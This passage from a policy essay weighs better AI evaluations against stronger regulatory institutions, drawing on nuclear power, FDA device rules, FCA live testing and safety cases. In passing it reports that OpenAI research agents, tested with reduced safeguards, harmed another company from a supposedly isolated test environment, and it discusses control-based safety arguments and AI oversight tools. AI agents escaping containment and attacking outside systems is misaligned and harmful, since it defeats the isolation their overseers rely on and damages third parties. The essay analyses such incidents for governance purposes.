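A Hoover Institution paper argues that enforcement is fundamentally different from earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses because it is difficult to verify what developers do. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) objects to governing AI as a single thing, because it consists of layers that may need different rules. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a law labeling all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk puts software that reads scanned forms in the same category as software that decides claims.

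Critics of structural reform often cite American nuclear power as a warning, and its history supports part of their case. In 1974 regulators adopted a rule on emergency cooling that required engineers to use specified, deliberately pessimistic assumptions when calculating how a reactor would behave after a pipe broke. Later research showed that these calculations greatly exaggerated the heat, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not allow realistic methods as an alternative until 1988.

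Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear regulators paid most attention to the risk of a sudden break in a large pipe. The accident instead involved a small valve that stuck open and operators who misread their instruments. The presidential commission that investigated it criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for neglecting such minor failures and human error. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by requiring excellent tests for biological weapons risks while AI agents cause harm in less dramatic ways.

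The historical evidence that licensing ruined the industry is weaker. Orders for new reactors had collapsed before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive. In a 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the rise in construction costs from 1976 to 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. Safety rules can add to those expenses, so regulation may account for part of the rise. But two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia opened about seven years late and at more than double the original cost estimate, even though they used a licensing process that the NRC had streamlined in 1989.

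The Nuclear Regulatory Commission helped pay for the research that exposed the faults in the 1974 rule. Changing the rule took far too long, but without a regulator there might have been less research. The history of nuclear power therefore doesn't show that governments should wait for the science before creating a regulator.

Legislators can reduce the risk of a law going out of date by setting duties instead of metrics. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year. After four years, developers could match a model at SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations with about 6 × 10²⁴, and the law would not cover the new model. A duty to find out by the best available method whether a model can break into protected networks would not go out of date in this way.

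In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend a related change, which is to have statutes cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses, so that legislators would not have to predict which model will be dangerous. Ball supports this even though he also sees a strong case against broad regulation of AI in advance. The weakness of a duty to use the best available method is that somebody has to judge whether a developer did so. A regulator unable to make that judgment might accept whatever the developer chose.

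Expiry dates are another remedy. They can keep a bad rule from lasting for decades, but they can also give companies another opportunity to weaken a good one. In the United States, for example, the law that lets the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs lapses every five years unless Congress renews it. Legislators can use each renewal to change the review deadlines and other terms, but the FDA negotiates those terms with the industry first.

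### Existing law and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose a central regulator and go further, arguing that the most important defences against AI risks do not involve controlling models.

- Existing laws already cover many harms from AI.
- Liability and better defences throughout society can deal with most of the rest.
- Central control over models would concentrate power and would not stop people who ignored it.
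- Conclusion: governments should strengthen what they have instead of creating an AI authority.

*Freedom First*, from the libertarian group The Advocates, stresses that laws on fraud, consumer protection and civil rights already apply when someone uses AI. According to *Radical Optionality*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer also prefers existing law and soft law, partly because governments have a poor record with new technologies. British regulators take a similar view of existing law on discrimination.

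Narayanan and Kapoor reject licences for building powerful models because the necessary knowledge is widespread and criminals would ignore the requirement. They add that if only a few companies could build models, a flaw in one model would affect everyone who relied on it. They also see limits to controlling the model itself, and give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into revealing a password. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference depends on what the sender does next. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it.

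Under the definitions used here, Narayanan and Kapoor support capacity building and oppose a central licensing authority. The policies they think governments would not regret, whatever happens to AI, include more technical expertise in government, transparency requirements, adverse event reporting and whistleblower protection. They also want several regulators instead of one. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that enforcing even existing laws will require new tools.

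Liability also depends on institutions. Suppose an AI agent causes $10 million of damage, but the victim has only a 30% chance of discovering who was responsible. The developer's expected liability is $3 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $5 million to prevent the damage. A duty to report incidents promptly would raise the victim's chance of identifying the developer and bring the expected liability closer to $10 million. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that uncertainty about causes limits liability, and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

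By May 2026 they were less satisfied with how governments had responded. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls the US government's work on resilience "underwhelming" and reports no concrete federal action even on auditing and transparency, which people on both sides of the debate support. Narayanan's undated slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, are more optimistic about how prepared society is for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

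The May essay still defends resilience, partly because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. But it warns that if governments do not invest in resilience, events will force them into extraordinary measures. According to the essay, such measures have three features: they restrict activity before any harm has occurred, burden people who did not cause the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking. A month later, the Commerce Department's export controls on Fable 5 had all three.

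The attack on Hugging Face in July was a more direct challenge. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that a system would have to prove itself in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions, and that badly behaved systems would fail those early tests. OpenAI reports that the main model behind the attack was for internal research only and was undergoing an evaluation with reduced safeguards. The agents harmed another company from a test setting that was supposed to be isolated. Email filters and consumer law barely affect what happens in a developer's own test environment.

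The incident also gives some support to resilience, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off the agents itself. The Medicare case counts against it, because the Australian government did not notice the access. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses that case to show that even the EU's reporting duty has important limits. LawAI wants mandatory reports and the power to investigate serious incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor's programme already included reporting, so the events of 2026 strengthen the case for the part of it that needs public institutions. The same events give reason to doubt the pair's confidence that developers' testing is a safe stage.

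### Objections to all reform and to particular designs

Two of these arguments would count against nearly any reform if their strongest versions were true. The first is that industries always turn regulation against the public, so a new AI regulator would do harm. But Carpenter and Moss found little credible evidence of capture that severe. The second is that governments cannot manage ordinary lawmaking and administration, so they could not build a good regulator either. The record on resilience makes this a serious worry in the United States, but it applies equally to enforcing existing law, so it is not a reason to prefer enforcement to reform.

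The other objections depend on the design.

| Argument | Designs it counts against most | Designs it largely spares |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Rules that cannot start until many standards and authorities are ready | Testing units; simple reporting duties |
| Ordinary, weak capture | Licences that exclude competitors; examiners that developers pay directly | Publicly funded inspectors whose work outsiders can check |
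| Premature rules | Fixed thresholds and pass marks in statute | Duties on developers, with regular review |
| Existing law and resilience | A central authority that licenses all powerful models | More skills and money for existing agencies |

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology raises a further objection to requiring approval before release. In comments reproduced by the advocacy group Encode, she argues that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use models internally. Barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and would lengthen the period in which only the developer can examine its most advanced models. American courts might also treat compulsory approval as an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The Hugging Face attack supports Toner's point about internal use, since a review before release would not have covered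 a model that OpenAI was using only for research. An inspectorate with a legal right to examine models inside the company would avoid her objection and would have no power to keep competitors off the market.

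## Whether evaluation and institutions can replace each other

An inspectorate with access to a developer's models would still need good tests, and its findings would be useless if nobody acted on them. Economists call two things substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, as with buses and taxis, and complements if it makes the other more valuable, as with printers and ink. If better tests and stronger institutions were substitutes, a government could fund whichever was cheaper and neglect the other.

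### A model with three factors

Suppose an overseer corrects a hazard only if somebody detects it, understands it and acts on it. Then:

chance of correction = *d* × *u* × *a*

Here *d* is the chance that somebody detects the hazard, *u* the chance that the overseer understands a detected hazard, and *a* the chance that the overseer acts effectively on a hazard it understands. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these chances.

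| Case | Detected | Understood | Acted on | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak action | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 9% |
| with better tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 13.5% |
| with more power to act | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 18% |
| with both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Weak detection | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14.4% |
| with better tests | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 43.2% |
| with certain action | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 16% |

In the first case, better tests add 4.5 percentage points and more power adds 9. Doing both adds 18, more than the 13.5 total of the separate gains, so the two remedies are complements in this model. Neither can fully replace the other, because perfect detection would raise the rate in the first case only to 15%, and certain action would raise the rate in the second only to 16%.

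An increase of a given size helps most when it goes to the smallest of the three numbers, but cost also matters. If the extra power in the first case cost more than twice as much as the better tests, the tests would be better value.

The multiplication is sound, because each number applies only to hazards that got through the previous step. But changing one number may also change the others. A law that doubles *a* to 0.6 might also give evaluators a right of access, which could raise *d* to 0.8 and the chance of correction to 24%. Or developers might respond to the new power by sharing less. If *d* fell to 0.3, the chance of correction would return to 9%.

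Better tests can also lower *u*, as in the review queue described earlier. Of 100 hazards in the first case, somebody detects 60 and the staff understand 30. If new tests detect 90 but the staff still have time to understand only 30, *u* falls from a half to a third and the overseer corrects no more hazards than before. The model also leaves out deterrence. A developer that expects a regulator to act may create fewer hazards.

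### Two domains with different weaknesses

Medical AI resembles the case of weak detection. According to *AEGIS*, an article about monitoring medical AI, the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026. The FDA can recall a dangerous device, but its database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss produces no single reportable event. Suppose a tool spots 90 of every 100 tumours when a hospital buys it, but only 80 three years later, after the hospital has replaced its scanners. Each of the ten extra misses looks like an ordinary error. Giving the FDA more power would do little to address this decline, but regularly measuring the tool's accuracy in hospitals could help a lot.

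Finance has a similar problem. *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* (Nassr and Mueller, 2026) explains that existing financial rules generally apply whatever technology a firm uses. But firms and supervisors struggle to validate complex models and to decide how much unfairness is acceptable, and they have little data on how firms use AI. Strong legal powers don't guarantee action. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* reports that in January 2026 a committee of British MPs accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of a "wait-and-see approach". If the MPs are right, *a* is well below 0.9 in British finance, and better tests would achieve less there than the table suggests.

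The hacking ability of frontier models resembles the case of weak action. AISI can detect it on its test ranges, but neither AISI nor the US Commerce Department's testing unit can block a release. The US executive order of June 2026 did not change this. Under the order, participating developers give "trusted partners", including companies that run critical infrastructure, first access to the models that are best at hacking. But the order gives no public criteria for choosing those partners, as Liu explains in her essay for the Federation of American Scientists. A better hacking test would not settle which companies should get a model, so Liu wants the federal standards agency to publish criteria.

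### Plans for changing a medical device

Some arrangements settle in advance what will follow from a test result. A company that significantly changes an authorised medical device must normally apply to the FDA again, which discourages it from improving AI software. Under a predetermined change control plan, the company can get permission for certain changes before it makes them:

1. The company includes a plan in its application for the device. It describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.
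2. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
3. The company makes one of the changes and tests it by the agreed method.
4. If the new version meets the agreed criteria, the company can release it without another application.

The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes will still need a new application. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a change control plan does not allow a company to use the device for a new purpose, replace its model without restriction or let the device keep learning by itself.

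One company has published the results of using such a plan. Its software, Fibresolve, reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 past patients. The plan had already required the study to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more in accuracy, both for patients with the disease and for those without it.

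The second version passed. It correctly identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the first version, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the study shows that the update did no serious harm, but not that it helped. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well, and the plan did not require the company to fix this.

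The device's developers ran this study themselves, on the same 300 patients they had used to validate the first version. If they judge every later update on those patients, they may choose changes that happen to suit that group, which is the kind of decay expected under the measurement-trap argument. The company must compare each update with the version the FDA originally authorised. This is sensible, because if it compared each update only with the one before, five updates that each lost 3 points could all pass, for a total loss of 15.

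Change control plans would be less useful for frontier models. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses introducing them in the EU, objects that they cover only changes a company can foresee when it applies. A frontier developer could say in advance how it will test a new safety classifier, but not what abilities its next model will have. Companies also accept these plans because the FDA could otherwise demand a new application, a power AISI does not have.

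### Testing AI on real customers

The FCA regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. In 2025 it proposed to help firms test AI applications in real markets and received 67 responses. According to the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), respondents warned that a model can behave very differently in use than in validation. Firms also didn't know when a model was good enough to release. Some asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or they needed 95%, and whether a model that only matched a human was ready.

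A firm applies for live testing with an AI application that it is ready to use. If the FCA selects the firm, FCA staff and Advai, which specialises in testing AI, help the firm plan how to evaluate and monitor the application and manage the risks. The firm then tests the application in live use, and the FCA uses what it learns to inform its approach to AI. The FCA's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Helps Firms To Test AI Safely* (2025) lists seven firms in the first group, including NatWest and Monzo, and describes applications that give financial advice or help people deal with debt. The second group of eight firms, including Barclays and UBS, began testing in April 2026. Its applications include payments by AI agents and the detection of money laundering.

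There is little evidence yet of how well the FCA's live testing works. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. In October 2026 it published 20 case studies of good and poor practice, which drew partly on live testing, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026). National Law Review reports that some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance, so staff had no clear way to raise risks when they emerged. One firm tested AI-refined replies to complaints on a sample of consumers, who found them clearer. The FCA also drew on its ordinary supervision and on talks with industry, so these findings can't be credited to live testing.

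The participants are volunteers, and firms with careless AI practices are unlikely to apply. Respondents wanted the FCA to keep live testing separate from its supervision of firms, which would encourage firms to be candid about their problems. But if supervisors never hear what the testers found, live testing will improve the detection of problems without making the FCA more likely to act on them.

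### Making the developer prove safety

In a safety case, a developer argues that its system is safe enough for a particular use and supports each step of the argument with evidence. Regulators can then refuse permission because of a gap in the argument, whereas regulators who rely on their own tests have to find a danger before they can object. This shift in the burden of proof matters for AI because failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that a model lacks it.

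The developer first states which harm must not happen and in what setting, then breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Reviewers look for flaws, and the regulator accepts the case, adds conditions or rejects it. The developer must revise the case when the system or its use changes.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model can be trusted not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. OpenAI could hardly argue that its models are unable to cause a catastrophe by hacking now that they have solved AISI's hardest range, so it would have to rely on safeguards. The classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 would be useful evidence for such an argument, but the company would still have to show that attackers could not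 easily find another technique.

Safety cases have a longer record in other industries. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for every offshore installation. It also recommended that responsibility for offshore safety move from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. The government did both, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the safety cases from that of the more independent regulator.

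A developer's duty to prove safety protects the public only if reviewers are able and willing to reject a bad proof. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had missed the danger and had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and those who should have checked their work failed to do so.

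### AI that helps the overseers

In all three arrangements, tests supply information and people interpret it. But AI might do some of the interpreting, and a technical tool could then provide what, according to the argument for institutions, only a capable institution can.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes the most developed case for this, though mainly about AI that government agencies use in their own work. He argues that American government has faced a dilemma since it created its first modern regulator, for the railways, in 1887. Agencies need experts to govern complex technology, but courts, Congress and the public then struggle to understand what the experts do. In response, the law came to require records, reasons and procedures, which judges can check without assessing the science. These requirements have accumulated, and a recent change to one number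 in an air quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

Caputo thinks AI could make the substance of agencies' work easier to check. A congressional aide could ask an AI system which assumptions an agency's cost estimate depends on and how different assumptions would change it. AI could also check every decision in a programme where people can check only a sample. Caputo argues that the alternative to AI review is often no review at all. He would not let AI settle conflicts of values, such as how much privacy to give up for security, because an agency could then use the AI's answer to hide a political choice.

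In Britain, a July 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) recommended that the regulator adopt an "AI-enabled agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents would do part of the supervising.

Caputo also says his proposal works only if the effort of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what people oversee. Otherwise, the new audits will just add paperwork. If a system becomes 100 times as complex, checking it takes 100 times the effort if effort grows in proportion to complexity, but only 10 times if it grows with the square root. Caputo expects slower growth because checking an answer generally takes less effort than producing it and because one audit of an AI system can support many decisions.

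The main objection is that somebody must still vouch for the overseeing system. METR's investigators used AI agents to read the Hugging Face transcripts and were slow to catch some of the agents' mistakes. Caputo accepts that someone has to audit the tools. He wants agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, known faults and changes. Courts would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable if an independent party had verified that the agency met specified auditing standards. Internal auditors would do some of the work, and outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office would check it.

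An agency could test an oversight tool by planting known errors. But a tool that finds planted errors may miss real ones, and a tool built on a developer's model may share the blind spots of the model it is checking. The number of problems caught also depends on how staff use the tool. Suppose the tool and a human reviewer each miss 10% of problems. If both check everything and their misses are independent, 1% of problems go undetected. If the human reads only what the tool flags, 19% go undetected.

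Finding an independent auditor within the US government has also become harder. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended Congress's long-standing ability to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so it is a better candidate than a unit in an executive department.

AI assistance therefore weakens the contrast between the two remedies at the interpretation step, but it helps much less with the later steps. In the case of weak action, raising *u* from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the chance of correction from 9% to 16.2%, and even perfect understanding would raise it only to 18%. Caputo himself says that AI cannot make legislators oversee an agency if they don't want to.

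### What should come first

If time is short, which remedy should come first depends on how long each takes as well as how much it adds. Suppose 100 hazards arise each year in the case of weak action, better tests take one year to build, and institutional reform takes four. All three plans in this table lead to 27 corrections a year from the sixth year onwards.

| Plan | Corrected in year 1 | Each of years 2–4 | Year 5 | Five-year total |
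|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, then reform | 9 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 63 |
| Reform, then tests | 9 | 9 | 18 | 54 |
| Both at once | 9 | 13.5 | 27 | 76.5 |

Tests should go first here because they are ready much sooner, even though reform adds twice as much. If reform took less than two years, it should go first. Doing both at once is better than either, and it is usually possible because engineers build the tests and legislators write the laws.

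Some institutional changes are also quick, such as California's reporting duties. For frontier models, a reasonable order would be to require prompt incident reports and give existing testing units a legal right of access, then hire more people to interpret the information. Drafting a law for a new regulator should start at the same time, since it will take longest. For medical AI, hospitals should start measuring accuracy regularly before the FDA gets more powers.

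Advocates of evaluation would object to granting legal powers before anyone has agreed what counts as dangerous. They could point to the suspension of Fable 5, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about this question. Advocates of institutional reform would reply that tests built in the first year will be out of date by the fifth, but a good institution can keep replacing them. They would add that OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May 2026, but no outside body could order a halt before the attack in July.

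The two sides might accept letting the government order a short halt that lapses unless the government produces evidence to justify it. Under a 14-day limit, the government would have had to justify its restrictions on Fable 5, or let them lapse, four days before it lifted them.
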